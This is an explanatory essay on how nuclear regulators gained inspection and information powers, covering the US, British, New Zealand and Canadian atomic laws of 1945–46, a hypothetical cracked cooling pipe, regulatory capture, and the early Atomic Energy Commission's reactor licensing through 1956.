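# How nuclear regulators gained inspection and information powers, when they were created, and what carries over to other dangerous technologies

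## What does a regulator of a dangerous technology need to find out, and how can it?

Nuclear regulators are public bodies that decide who may build and run nuclear plants, check that the plants meet safety rules, and can order repairs or closure. The United States has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and Britain has the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, writes safety standards for national regulators and separately checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. All of them depend on two legal powers. Inspection rights let officials enter a site, examine its equipment and records, and question its staff. Information powers let them require people to report, keep records, hand over documents or testify, even without a visit.

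Governments first claimed inspection and information powers over atomic energy in 1945 and 1946, when there was no private nuclear industry to object. Regulators separate from the bodies that built reactors came much later. People trying to control chemical and biological weapons, and more recently artificial intelligence, have used the nuclear case as a model or at least a comparison.

### Reactors, fuel and bombs

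A nuclear power reactor uses the heat from splitting atoms to boil water. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom can split, a process called fission. The split releases heat and more neutrons, which split other atoms in a chain reaction. Operators hold the reaction at a steady rate, and the heat makes steam that spins a turbine. There are more than 400 commercial reactors worldwide, 94 of them in the United States, according to *NUCLEAR 101* (2025) by the US Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy.

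A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms continue to decay. Pumps and pipes must keep cooling the fuel, or it may melt. About half the core of one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in 1979, in an accident that NRC's *Our History* traces to small equipment failures. Nuclear inspectors therefore spend a good deal of their time on pumps and pipes.

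Nuclear power is linked to weapons through its fuel. According to NRC's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and fuel makers enrich it to about 5%. Bomb makers typically want something nearer 90%, but the equipment that enriches uranium to 5% can also enrich it further. A reactor that makes electricity from uranium also makes plutonium, which works in a bomb too. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, which can absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium within days. This happens whatever the reactor's owner intends, though someone still has to separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. The early atomic laws used the term "fissionable material" for, roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium.

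"Nuclear inspection" can mean either of two jobs. An accident-safety inspector checks whether the plant could hurt its workers or neighbours, by looking at pumps, welds, procedures and training. A safeguards inspector checks whether all the nuclear material is still where the owner recorded it, by looking at ledgers, seals and fuel stores. A plant can pass one inspection and fail the other. Its owner might run the reactor safely while secretly removing plutonium, or account for all the material while neglecting the pipes. A national safety regulator usually deals with a company, while the IAEA's safeguards inspectors enter under agreements with states.

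### Who chooses what the regulator sees

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) argues that US agencies need to know how large and how likely a hazard is, what causes it, what might reduce it, and what each remedy would cost or what else it might disrupt. Companies hold most of that knowledge and readily share the part that makes them look good. The paper treats getting the rest as a strategic game, and opens by quoting a 1950 US Supreme Court judgment about getting information from those "most interested in not" providing it. It also argues that a firm that deals with its regulator constantly has more reason to be candid than one that rarely does, because it will need to be believed next time. By that reasoning, nuclear operators should be franker than most businesses. They may still be tempted to keep quiet about any single embarrassing fact, and regulators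 have developed several ways around that.

A regulator has the most bargaining power during the **licence application**, because the company cannot build or operate until officials agree. The IAEA's 2018 guide *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* divides a complex plant's life into seven steps, from siting and design to release from regulatory control, and advises regulators to demand more information before each one. The applicant writes the documents, but the regulator decides what questions they must answer and can check the answers with its own calculations. An application describes the plant as designed, but plants age, so many countries require a full safety review about every ten years. Regulators also approve significant modifications. The operator ranks its own modifications by importance and submits those it considers significant, and inspectors check the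 ranking.

**Required records and reports** keep the regulator informed after it grants the licence. NRC's *Reporting Requirements* covers many subjects, including the theft or loss of radioactive material and radiation doses above the legal limits. The regulator decides what must be reported, and the operator takes the measurements and reports them. The reports therefore contain only what the operator measured, on subjects the regulator thought of in advance.

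**Incident notices** are faster. A US operator must telephone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within one, four or eight hours of various lesser events. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), lists these events. They include a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require (four hours) and serious damage to its main safety barriers (eight hours). The operator must also submit a written account of a reportable event within 60 days under the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*. Regulators write the definitions, but the operator initially decides whether an event fits one of them.

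Not all operators think the telephone calls are worthwhile. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate notice of events short of an emergency. The NRC agreed to consider the idea in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), but the requirement was still in the code in July 2026. Power Magazine reported that the NRC proposed 17 changes across its reactor rules that month, including the part that contains this requirement.

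A **subpoena** is a legal order to produce documents or testify. It lets the regulator choose what information to get, provided that it knows what to ask for. Coglianese and colleagues generally advise agencies to look for a willing source first, because compulsion creates a hostile relationship that is hard to undo. They make exceptions when the matter is urgent, when nobody is likely to cooperate, and when the agency wants to confirm something it already believes. An informal request can put some of the same pressure on a firm, since refusing may invite a closer investigation.

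**Visits** let officials see for themselves. The IAEA standard calls for free access to any facility at any time, within the limits of safe operation. Inspectors watch work, interview staff, read records and take their own measurements. For an *announced* visit, the regulator picks the date and subject, and the operator has time to make sure the right people are at work and the documents are ready. On an *unannounced* visit, perhaps at night, the inspector sees the plant in its ordinary state. To preserve the surprise, US rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, forbid plant staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The inspector decides where to look on either kind of visit, but the IAEA guide acknowledges that ordinary inspections may cover only small samples of what an operator does.

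**Permanent presence** eases the sampling problem. A resident inspector, a government official based at the plant, can follow a problem from week to week and choose each morning what to inspect. But the operator still controls what its managers say in front of the inspector.

**Whistleblowers** are employees who choose to tell the regulator what they know. Regulators can encourage this by protecting them. NRC rules forbid nuclear employers to fire, underpay or otherwise punish workers who report violations, and forbid settlements of employment disputes that would stop a worker from speaking to the agency. Regulators can also seek out informants themselves. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration, while building its case for regulating tobacco in the 1990s, tracked down current and former industry employees, promised them confidentiality and found that little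 more than an appeal to civic duty persuaded most of them to talk.

### A cracked pipe

Suppose a plant has two backup cooling lines, A and B, either of which could provide enough cooling alone. In March an engineer runs an ultrasonic test on line A and finds a crack that goes halfway through the pipe wall but does not leak. Her manager judges that the line would still work and puts off the repair until the plant shuts for refuelling in October.

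Suppose a pipe at a plant has cracked. The licence application is fifteen years old and describes a sound pipe. It shows the regulator only which steel the builder used and how often the operator promised to test it. The test log records the crack, assuming the engineer wrote it down and nobody softened the entry, but the log is kept at the plant. The operator's quarterly report has a line for overdue repairs, but this repair won't be counted there yet because it isn't overdue until October.

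Whether the manager must telephone anyone depends on which pipe has cracked. Under the US rule, serious damage to the piping that holds the reactor's coolant, one of the main safety barriers, requires notice within eight hours, but line A is only a backup. The rule also covers conditions that could have stopped a system from doing its safety job, but not the failure of a single component if duplicate equipment in the same system was available and working. Because line B works, the manager does not have to report the crack under that provision. But line B is the same age and made of the same steel, so a regulator who knew about the crack in A would want B tested that week.

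A subpoena would produce the log and the manager's emails, if anybody knew to issue one. An announced visit in May covers fire protection, so the inspectors don't examine line A. If it had covered cooling, they would have seen the log, along with an explanation that the manager had three weeks to prepare. An inspector who arrives unannounced one night in June sees how the crew really works, but insulation hides the crack, and she would have to pick that pipe out of hundreds and measure it. A resident inspector has a better chance of learning about the crack because staff will discuss the October repair at planning meetings all summer, but he still has to attend and ask why the line needs repairing.

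The engineer could settle the matter with one telephone call, naming the pipe and the page of the log, but she has the most to lose.

The example slightly overstates the value of whistleblowers, since it assumes that one person knows exactly what is wrong. In many accidents nobody does, and regulators have to find the problem through inspection and independent calculation. The example still shows why regulators want several sources of information, because what they learn from one can help them decide where to use another. Coglianese and colleagues give a real case from finance. In 2003 a tip to New York's attorney general suggested illegal trading in mutual funds, and it helped federal regulators work out which records to order the funds to produce.

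### Knowing and acting

If the engineer does call, the regulator has the information but needs a separate power to act on it. Access lets a regulator find things out, while authority to act lets it order a repair, impose a fine, add a condition to a licence, or suspend or withdraw the licence. Legislators can grant either without the other. An inspector with full access but no authority can only write to the manager about line A, and a minister who could close any reactor in the country but employs no inspectors would never hear of the pipe. The IAEA's safeguards inspectors are closer to the first case, since the agency can report a state that breaks its agreement but cannot shut down the state's reactor. In practice, authority also improves access, because a company answers questions more readily when it could lose its licence for refusing.

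A regulator with both powers may still not use them. If the ministry that regulates a plant also owns it and needs its electricity through the summer, it may let a repair wait until October. A regulator should therefore be independent, meaning separate from the bodies that build, own or promote the technology. The IAEA's 2018 companion guide on how regulators should organise themselves gives the main reason, which is that officials should be able to judge and enforce without pressure from interests that conflict with safety. The guide accepts that no public body can be independent of government in every respect, but says that a regulator's budget should not depend on the fines it collects or need approval from officials who promote nuclear power. A regulator also needs competence, because if it cannot check an operator's calculations, it has to take them on trust. In the United States, the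 same body promoted and regulated nuclear power for twenty years. According to the NRC, a 1954 law told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, and Congress did not abolish the commission until 1974.

A regulator can be independent on paper and still serve the industry. This is usually called regulatory capture, a term people often use loosely. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss have a tighter definition, quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* In substance, they say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. One lenient decision does not qualify, nor does an honest mistake that happens to please the companies. The definition's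 weak point is the term "public interest." Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, which at least gives an investigator a standard.

In the introduction to their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced the agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common, and they complain that writers allege capture on thin evidence. One piece of evidence these writers often cite is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, to a railroad president. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new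 federal railroad commission, because he expected such commissions to adopt the railroads' view as they aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted this.

The same caution applies to nuclear inspectors who get on well with plant staff. Their closeness may be a sign of capture, or it may be how they hear about line A. Coglianese and colleagues go further than most and suggest that selectively favouring individual firms can sometimes serve the public, if the firms give up information in return. That argument is uncomfortable for anyone who wants regulators to be both well informed and visibly independent of firms, and it is hard to settle without looking at particular cases.

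The history of each regulator offers better evidence. For each one, we can ask what access it had, when it got that access relative to the technology's progress and accidents, and why companies or states accepted inspection when they could expect it to take up their time, expose their secrets and sometimes lead to the loss of their right to operate.

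## What could governments demand under the first atomic laws of 1945 and 1946?

There was no nuclear industry to regulate yet, so the first atomic laws applied to government contractors, universities, miners, inventors and anyone else who might get hold of uranium or work out how to use it. New Zealand passed its law on 7 December 1945. President Truman signed the American one on 1 August 1946, Australia's followed two weeks later, Canada's took effect in October, and Britain's became law in November. Legislators gave officials many of the powers that nuclear regulators use today, but mainly to keep bomb material, and the knowledge of how to make it, under state control.

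### What Americans could no longer own

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned most private nuclear activity in the United States and regulated the rest. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all fissionable material in the country, including any later made with private money, for which the maker would be compensated. The AEC also owned every plant that could produce such material, except research facilities that it judged too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone else who produced fissionable material risked five years in prison. If they meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

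Private firms could still run the AEC's plants under contract. Each contract had to require the firm to send whatever reports the AEC thought appropriate, accept "frequent inspection" of all its work under the contract, and obey the AEC's safety and security rules. The largest private participants in the programme therefore accepted inspection as a condition of their contracts, and the inspectors represented the owner of the plant.

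Private owners could keep natural uranium and thorium, but anyone transferring more than trivial amounts after mining needed a licence. The AEC could order people who owned, refined or shipped these materials to report on them. It could not require reports on ore still in the ground, or on small quantities if reporting might discourage prospectors. AEC staff could inspect deposits without the owner's consent, but needed consent for exploratory work. No other provision of the Act explicitly allowed an inspection over someone's objection.

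### Reports, inspections and subpoenas

Section 10(c) gave the AEC a general power to inspect, and demand reports and records on, any activity under a licence to use atomic energy and any work in the research fields listed in section 3. Those fields ranged from nuclear theory to the medical use of radioactive material. Because Congress defined research to include "theoretical analysis," the power arguably covered a physicist working only at a blackboard. The AEC could choose when to use this power, but where research produced fissionable material, such as plutonium, it had to require regular reports and make frequent inspections.

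The main limit on section 10(c) was that a demand had to be necessary for the Act's purposes. Congress left out nearly everything a modern inspector would expect the law to specify, such as whether she could arrive unannounced, copy documents or question staff, so the AEC would have to settle those points by regulation or order. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed such an order faced a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison, or up to twenty years if they intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The AEC could also ask a court to enforce the order.

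Section 12(a)(3) let the AEC hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, and subpoena any person to testify or bring documents. Witnesses could not refuse to answer on grounds of self-incrimination, but those who claimed that privilege got immunity under an older statute. If somebody ignored a subpoena, the AEC had to go to a federal district court, which could order the person to comply and punish a further refusal as contempt. The AEC could use these powers for any of its functions, so in principle it could have used them to investigate an accident or to find out who was hoarding uranium.

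Section 7(c) contained a more unusual information power. To get a licence to use atomic energy commercially, a company had to agree to give the AEC whatever technical data about its activities the AEC thought necessary "to encourage similar activities by as many licensees as possible." Congress was worried about monopoly, and the same section required the AEC to refuse or restrict licences that might help one company shut out others. The power to demand data would have been strong, but there were no licensees to use it on. The AEC could not license any commercial use until it had reported on that use and Congress had held the report for 90 days in session.

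### Inventions and Restricted Data

Section 11 required inventors to report without being asked, unlike most information powers, which start with an official's request. Anyone who had made an invention useful for producing fissionable material, or for using it or atomic energy in a weapon, had to send the AEC a complete description within 60 days. The 60 days ran from the latest of three dates: when the Act passed, when the inventor finished the invention, or when the inventor had reason to believe it was useful for those purposes. An inventor who described it in a patent application within that time did not have to report separately, because the Commissioner of Patents had to show the AEC such applications anyway.

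Congress also took away much of the reward for atomic inventions. It barred new patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Civilian uses could still be patented, but the AEC could declare that such a patent affected the public interest, and any licensed company could then use the invention for a royalty. If the company and the patent owner could not agree on the royalty, the AEC set it.

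The Act also created a legal category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power, unless the AEC decided that publication would not harm national defence. Congress made no exception for facts that a private researcher had worked out without government help. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or execution, while those who only had reason to believe that the recipient would use it to injure the country faced up to ten years in prison. Contractors and licensees could not give an employee access to the data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had checked the employee and the AEC had approved them.

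Because the category included power production, a utility would have struggled to find out whether a reactor made commercial sense. The government could learn far more about private work than companies could learn about the government's. Companies could not own power reactors until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

### Britain's power of entry

British officials got a much more explicit right to enter premises. They could also demand information. Under section 4 of the UK Parliament's *Atomic Energy Act 1946*, the Minister of Supply, whose department ran the atomic programme, could send anyone a written notice requiring regular returns, with plans and drawings attached. The notice could cover uranium and other listed substances, the minerals that contained them, atomic plant, contracts and licences, and any other information the person held about their own atomic work or research. It was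 an offence to fail to answer or to knowingly or recklessly give false information.

Section 5 gave the minister's inspectors entry to any premises where they had reasonable grounds for believing that atomic work was under way, or that relevant materials or plant were present. They did not need a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. They could examine the premises and everything in them, and copy any document, either on site or by taking it away for up to seven days. Wilfully obstructing an inspector was an offence. Inspectors did not have to give advance notice, whereas the minister had to give landowners at least 28 days to object before his staff dug for uranium.

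The section did not require anyone to answer an inspector's questions, and the Act had no equivalent of the American subpoena for sworn testimony. In practice, a section 4 notice could force people to give much of the same information in writing, though they would have had time to think about their answers.

Members of Parliament noticed how broad the entry power was. In the October debate in Hansard (1946), the official record of Parliament, Prime Minister Clement Attlee conceded that it might look "very drastic" if the subject were anything else. Three days later Richard Law, speaking for the opposition, asked what would happen if an inspector had a bad reason for thinking that a building contained atomic work. He feared that the courts would accept the inspector's own opinion, as they had under the wartime rule that let the government detain people without trial. According to Hansard,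 the Attorney-General, Sir Hartley Shawcross, replied that the test was objective and that reasonable grounds would have to exist in fact. This was his own reading of the clause and would not have bound a court. The House then approved the clause with no recorded vote against it.

An offence under the British Act could bring up to five years' penal servitude. An individual could be fined up to £500, while a company's fine had no limit. The company's directors were also guilty unless they could prove that they had not consented to the offence and had taken proper care. The Act also made it an offence for anyone to disclose information obtained under it without the minister's authority. This protected firms against leaks by inspectors, but gave them less protection against the minister, who could authorise disclosure and was also in charge of the state's own atomic work.

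Section 11 separately forbade people to pass on descriptions of atomic plants or processes without the minister's consent. After criticism of the first draft, the government added a clause requiring the minister to consent if the information was not important for defence. British patent law changed less than American patent law. The patent office could delay an atomic application and forbid publication while the minister considered it, and an inventor whose application was still delayed after six months could recover the cost of the work.

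### How far the laws reached into a laboratory

A college physicist in the United States who was working with private money in 1947 did not need a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for the research itself, but she needed one to buy more than a small amount of uranium. The AEC could order her to keep records, send reports and accept an inspection, but did not have to. If her apparatus made any plutonium, it belonged to the AEC, which then had to inspect her frequently. She could keep the apparatus only if the AEC thought it was too small to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

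The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also had power over researchers because it was the only lawful supplier of enriched uranium. Congress told it to distribute enough for widespread independent research, but never enough for a weapon. The AEC had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety standards or used it for a purpose other than the one on their application. It could attach any reporting and inspection terms it chose to research it funded, but it could not use those terms to stop scientists from publishing anything the law allowed.

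In Britain, inspectors could enter a physicist's premises simply because she was doing atomic research. Parliament defined atomic work to include any preparatory or ancillary process, so inspectors did not have to wait until she had built anything. The definition left out natural radioactive decay, so a hospital that used only radium would probably have fallen outside it. The physicist needed a licence for research apparatus only if the minister made an order requiring one. One MP, in Hansard's *Atomic Energy Bill*, called the bill "precautionary legislation" and warned that on a strict reading every piece of nuclear physics equipment might need permission. However, the Act required the minister to use licences to keep materials and plant available for research, as far as practicable.

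New Zealand's *Atomic Energy Act 1945* gave universities more freedom than other people, who needed a minister's consent to possess plutonium or an atomic pile, the early name for a reactor. Universities and state laboratories could hold 20 pounds each of uranium and thorium, and could build a pile of up to 1,000 watts, less than many electric kettles use. Secondary schools could keep a pound of each metal. The power to enter land was aimed at finding minerals. *Atomic Energy*, a December 1945 report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, described a bill that would let officials enter land to survey for uranium and fine people up to £50 for obstructing them. The government required anyone who found uranium to report it, and expected to get the metal as a by-product of gold mining.

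Canada gave its powers to a five-member Atomic Energy Control Board. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which replaced the board in 2000, says the 1946 Act created the board to supervise atomic energy and to let Canada take part in international control. The board could make regulations, including some to keep atomic information secret. By December 1947 it had issued rules on dealings in fissionable substances to keep them out of "improper hands," according to *This is Canada* (1947).

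The extent of the board's authority over Canadian laboratories is less clear. Michael Binder, then president of the successor agency, says in Capkun's *Canada's nuclear safety watchdog celebrates 70 years* (2016) that regulating the industry's research was at first the board's only job. But the agency's *Canada's nuclear history* dates the board's regulatory role over research at Chalk River, the government's main nuclear laboratory, to 1956–1965. Perhaps the board had authority over research in general for ten years before applying it to Chalk River, where most of the research happened.

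### Why governments wanted these powers

The American powers grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and Walker (1984), who then worked for the NRC, traces the legislation to War Department planning in 1944. The department's ideas reached Congress in autumn 1945 as the May-Johnson bill, which implied military control of the new agency. Atomic scientists and others objected that its supporters were rushing it, and a committee led by Senator Brien McMahon drafted the alternative that became the 1946 Act. The Act put civilians in charge and included a committee of officers to represent the armed forces.

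That fight was largely about who would run the agency. The state monopoly survived with the support of some of the most conservative politicians in Congress, who had spent their careers opposing big government. Mazuzan and Walker attribute this to the wartime legacy and fear of the Soviet Union. The AEC's main functions were to produce fissionable material and make weapons, and it postponed major civilian projects until the weapons programme was in good order. On this account, inspection was one of the tools of a monopoly, because a government that claimed all the plutonium in the country needed a way to find out whether anyone else had any.

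Attlee gave much the same reason in Britain. He told the Commons that the government had to be able to discover unauthorised activities, and that a plant built for civil power could also produce bomb material. He also wanted to prepare for international control, which the United Nations was then discussing. The American government had its own proposal in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Law thought the bill looked like every other Labour monopoly, with forms to fill in and "inspectors to be placated," but he accepted the argument about international control. He said that no international authority could work unless each country first controlled atomic energy at home.

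The title of Australia's *Atomic Energy (Control of Materials) Act 1946* also gives the defence of the country as the Act's purpose. A later bill summary from the Parliament of Canada described the Canadian regulator's original concern as chiefly national security.

### Were these safety regulators?

The 1946 laws came before commercial nuclear power but after the technology itself, since two cities had already been bombed and Congress was transferring working plants from the army to the AEC. The laws are therefore not an example of governments creating safety regulators before a dangerous technology arrived, although people sometimes cite them as one.

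The American law did include safety powers. The AEC could set binding standards to protect health and reduce the danger of explosions. It had to refuse fissionable material to anyone not equipped to meet them, and future licensees would have to meet them too. In New Zealand, *The Press* reported that the bill limited university apparatus to a scale that would not endanger the public. In Britain, Attlee cited the "danger of disastrous accident" from uncontrolled experiments as one reason for the government to do the work itself, but the British Act does not mention health or safety.

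The American safety powers did not cover most of the danger, because the AEC owned the large plants and Congress excluded it from the definition of a "person" whom the Act's prohibitions could bind. The AEC had statutory divisions for research, production, engineering and military application, but none for safety or inspection. An outside check came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of eighteen legislators that could subpoena witnesses and hire experts, and that the AEC had to keep "fully and currently informed." But a committee of politicians was a poor substitute for technical inspectors. The early agencies therefore seem to have been created to control atomic energy, though some also had safety powers over other people.

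### How often did officials use the powers?

Figures on entries, notices and subpoenas against private parties in these years are hard to find. Indirect evidence suggests that inspectors rarely had a private plant to visit. American companies could not own a plant of any significant size, and the AEC was in no hurry to license civilian uses. Attlee told the Commons that the great bulk of British technical information was already in government hands, because government establishments had produced it or supervised the work. Universities and firms were doing atomic research under government contracts, so a minister could often learn about it from reports the government had paid for. Attlee also said that the powers to take over mineral rights might never be used, since Britain seemed unlikely to have much uranium.

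The powers may still have had an effect. Officials probably used reporting rules and material licences more than their powers of entry, and scientists may have answered letters more promptly because they knew an inspector could take their notebooks. Britain's section 5 is still on the statute book, with amendments. But legislators passed these powers when almost no business stood to lose by them, so their easy passage is only weak evidence that an established industry would have accepted the same terms.

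## How did the United States begin to inspect private reactors?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reviewed the safety of its own reactors before it regulated private ones. In June 1947, when no American company could own a reactor, it set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. "Safeguard" here meant protection against accidents, not the tracking of bomb material, as it later came to mean internationally. The committee could only advise, but the AEC used the committee's methods in licensing when Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954.

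### The worst accident anyone could imagine

Engineers in most industries had learned about safety from their failures. Teller thought this too dangerous for reactors because a single error might endanger a whole city, so the failures "had to be on paper." According to Mazuzan and Walker, the committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to add equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse accident, and if they found a plausible one, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate.

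The procedure put the burden of proof on the designers and did not require anyone to visit a plant, but it missed any accident that nobody at the review thought of. The committee's first engineer told Teller that safety rules should rest on experience, of which there was almost none. The engineer resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. Some of Teller's friends, who wanted reactors quickly, called the panel the "Committee for Reactor Prevention."

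By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report on each planned reactor, usually before it decided whether to build at the site. The designers had to describe the plant, list every hazard they knew of, and estimate how much radioactive material might escape in a failure and what damage it would do. They had to include the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their estimates. The report also had to cover earthquakes, drainage and weather at the site, the number of people living nearby, and any important factories or defence plants within range. AEC staff read the report, then passed it to the committee, which called in the contractor if the design was new or raised a serious problem.

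In 1953 the AEC merged the panel with another that had advised on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The commissioners did not ask the original panel or the new committee how much risk was worth accepting for the sake of the reactor programme, since they believed they could not delegate that decision.

### The powers in the 1954 Act

With the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress let companies own reactors, but the government still owned the enriched uranium and plutonium inside them. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, finds that the country had no urgent need for the electricity. Officials were more worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

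Section 101 made it a crime to make or possess a reactor without a licence, with up to five years in prison for wilful offenders. Under section 185, a company first applied for a construction permit. After building the plant, it updated its application. The AEC then had to issue an operating licence if it found that the plant matched the application and would operate in line with the law and the AEC's rules, and if there was no other good reason to refuse. Congress did not say clearly how sure the AEC had to be about safety before issuing a construction permit.

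Section 182 gave the AEC broad power to demand information from licence applicants. They had to state under oath the plant's specific characteristics, its location, its fuel and anything else the AEC considered necessary for judging whether the public would be adequately protected. The AEC could also require further written statements at any time until the licence expired.

Section 161 renewed the AEC's subpoena power from the 1946 Act. It also kept the AEC's power to inspect and to demand reports and records, and extended that power to companies with reactor licences. Congress again left the details of inspections to the AEC.

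Section 25, which was new, required the AEC to have an Inspection Division to gather information on whether licensees, contractors and the AEC's own officers and employees were obeying the law and the rules. If inspectors found conditions that would have justified refusing a licence, the AEC could revoke it under section 186. In cases of extreme importance to safety or defence, the AEC could take over the plant and run it before going through the usual procedures.

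Congress limited these powers in two ways that mattered later. Section 104, which covered reactors meant to demonstrate that the technology had practical value, required the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would let it meet its duties on defence and public safety. The AEC and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took "practical value" to mean that reactors could compete on price with other sources of electricity. None yet could, so the first commercial power plants all counted as demonstrations and came under the minimum rule.

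Under Section 110, plants that contractors built or ran for the AEC needed no licence. This exempted most of the reactors in the country.

### One agency for two jobs

Mazuzan and Walker report that members of the Joint Committee considered creating a separate regulator in 1954. They decided against it mainly because two agencies would have competed for the few nuclear engineers available. They also feared that the agencies would work at cross-purposes while the technology was still young. Having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power created a conflict of interest, but they considered this a minor drawback.

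The AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, and its chief regulator, Harold Price, made a fuller case for a single agency in late 1956. They argued that good scientists would not join a body that only regulated, and that regulators needed daily contact with the AEC's laboratories to keep up. This was a serious argument, since the AEC's own programme was producing much of the available knowledge about reactor accidents. But that also left the regulators relying on evidence from the people whose reactors they were supposed to judge. They did not control the AEC's safety research and could only ask the researchers for information.

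In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill atomic power at birth. Walker points out that officials and companies knew a bad accident could destroy the industry. They thought the safety problems could be solved, but were less confident that anyone would build the reactors. Libby's remark therefore does not show that he was careless about accidents.

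### The first regulators

Price, a lawyer who had joined the AEC in 1947, began organising its regulatory work in October 1954. The part-time safeguards committee could no longer keep up. It had met twenty times in its first six years, then seven times in about a year. In April 1955 the AEC therefore formed a small full-time group to evaluate reactor hazards. The official who had to supervise the group did not want the extra responsibility.

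The hazards group soon moved into Price's new Division of Civilian Application, which licensed companies and also helped them get into the nuclear business. By the end of 1955 the division had 85 people in Washington and 58 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the Oak Ridge staff handled radioactive isotopes for hospitals and laboratories, and many of the Washington staff did paperwork. When the hazards group joined the division, it consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year the group had fourteen professionals.

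The AEC put all the work of checking compliance in a separate Division of Inspection. While Price's staff and the safeguards committee judged an application, the division followed the plant's design and the progress of construction. The AEC also relied on the prospect of inspection to avoid writing detailed rules. Price's first draft of the rules on nuclear fuel would have made companies keep double-entry accounts, take physical inventories and send regular reports. The commissioners found it too exacting, so he removed those requirements. He told them that a company could keep its records on the back of an envelope as long as the AEC could come and look at them. He expected companies to guard the material for their own sake, since it was worth more than gold.

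Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, objected that an enemy collecting material for a bomb would not care how much it was worth. Price replied that inspections would be a further obstacle, and the looser rule was adopted. The AEC later had to rely on the same argument about self-interest for safety, where it is weaker because a company does not bear the whole cost of an accident.

Congress overruled the AEC on the licensing of reactor operators. Strauss had wanted to make plant managers responsible for their operators, but members of the Joint Committee insisted that each operator hold a federal licence. One senator argued that an operator who pulled the wrong lever could affect the whole community. When the commissioners discussed the rule in April 1955, it applied to four people, all at a university reactor in North Carolina.

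Price also had to decide how to handle unfinished designs. His rules let the AEC issue a conditional construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and operate the plant at its chosen site without undue risk, and that the missing information would come later. General Manager Kenneth Fields expected to use such permits for all the early power plants.

Much of the negotiation took place in long private meetings before the company applied. The public could read the application in a document room in Washington, but not the staff's safety analysis or the safeguards committee's report. Outsiders could ask for a hearing, but they usually learned the AEC's reasons only after it had issued the permit, if at all.

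### A breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder makes at least as much new fuel, in the form of plutonium, as it uses up. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor. Sodium carries heat very well, but it can burn or explode if it meets air or water.

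The AEC's only experience with this kind of reactor came from a small experimental one in Idaho. A reactor's chain reaction should slow as the reactor heats up, but under some conditions the Idaho reactor's had sped up. In November 1955, scientists were investigating this when the operator misunderstood a signal and began a slow shutdown instead of the fast one that was needed. The chief scientist triggered the fast shutdown himself. The incident lasted about two seconds, and part of the core melted.

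The safeguards committee discussed the Michigan plant on 3 June 1956 and wrote to the AEC three days later. It said there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could operate at that site without danger to the public. The committee wanted experiments to explain the Idaho reactor's behaviour and to show that melted fuel could not suddenly collect into a mass that would restart the chain reaction and break open the containment building. It also doubted that the answers would arrive before the company planned to start the reactor.

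The members agreed on the letter but differed in how confident they were that the experiments would provide the necessary assurance. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the review, was about 95% confident, while some of his colleagues put the chance as low as 50%. Brooks's main concern was that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, that these can come from apparently trivial details, and that experiments designed to answer known questions will not reveal them.

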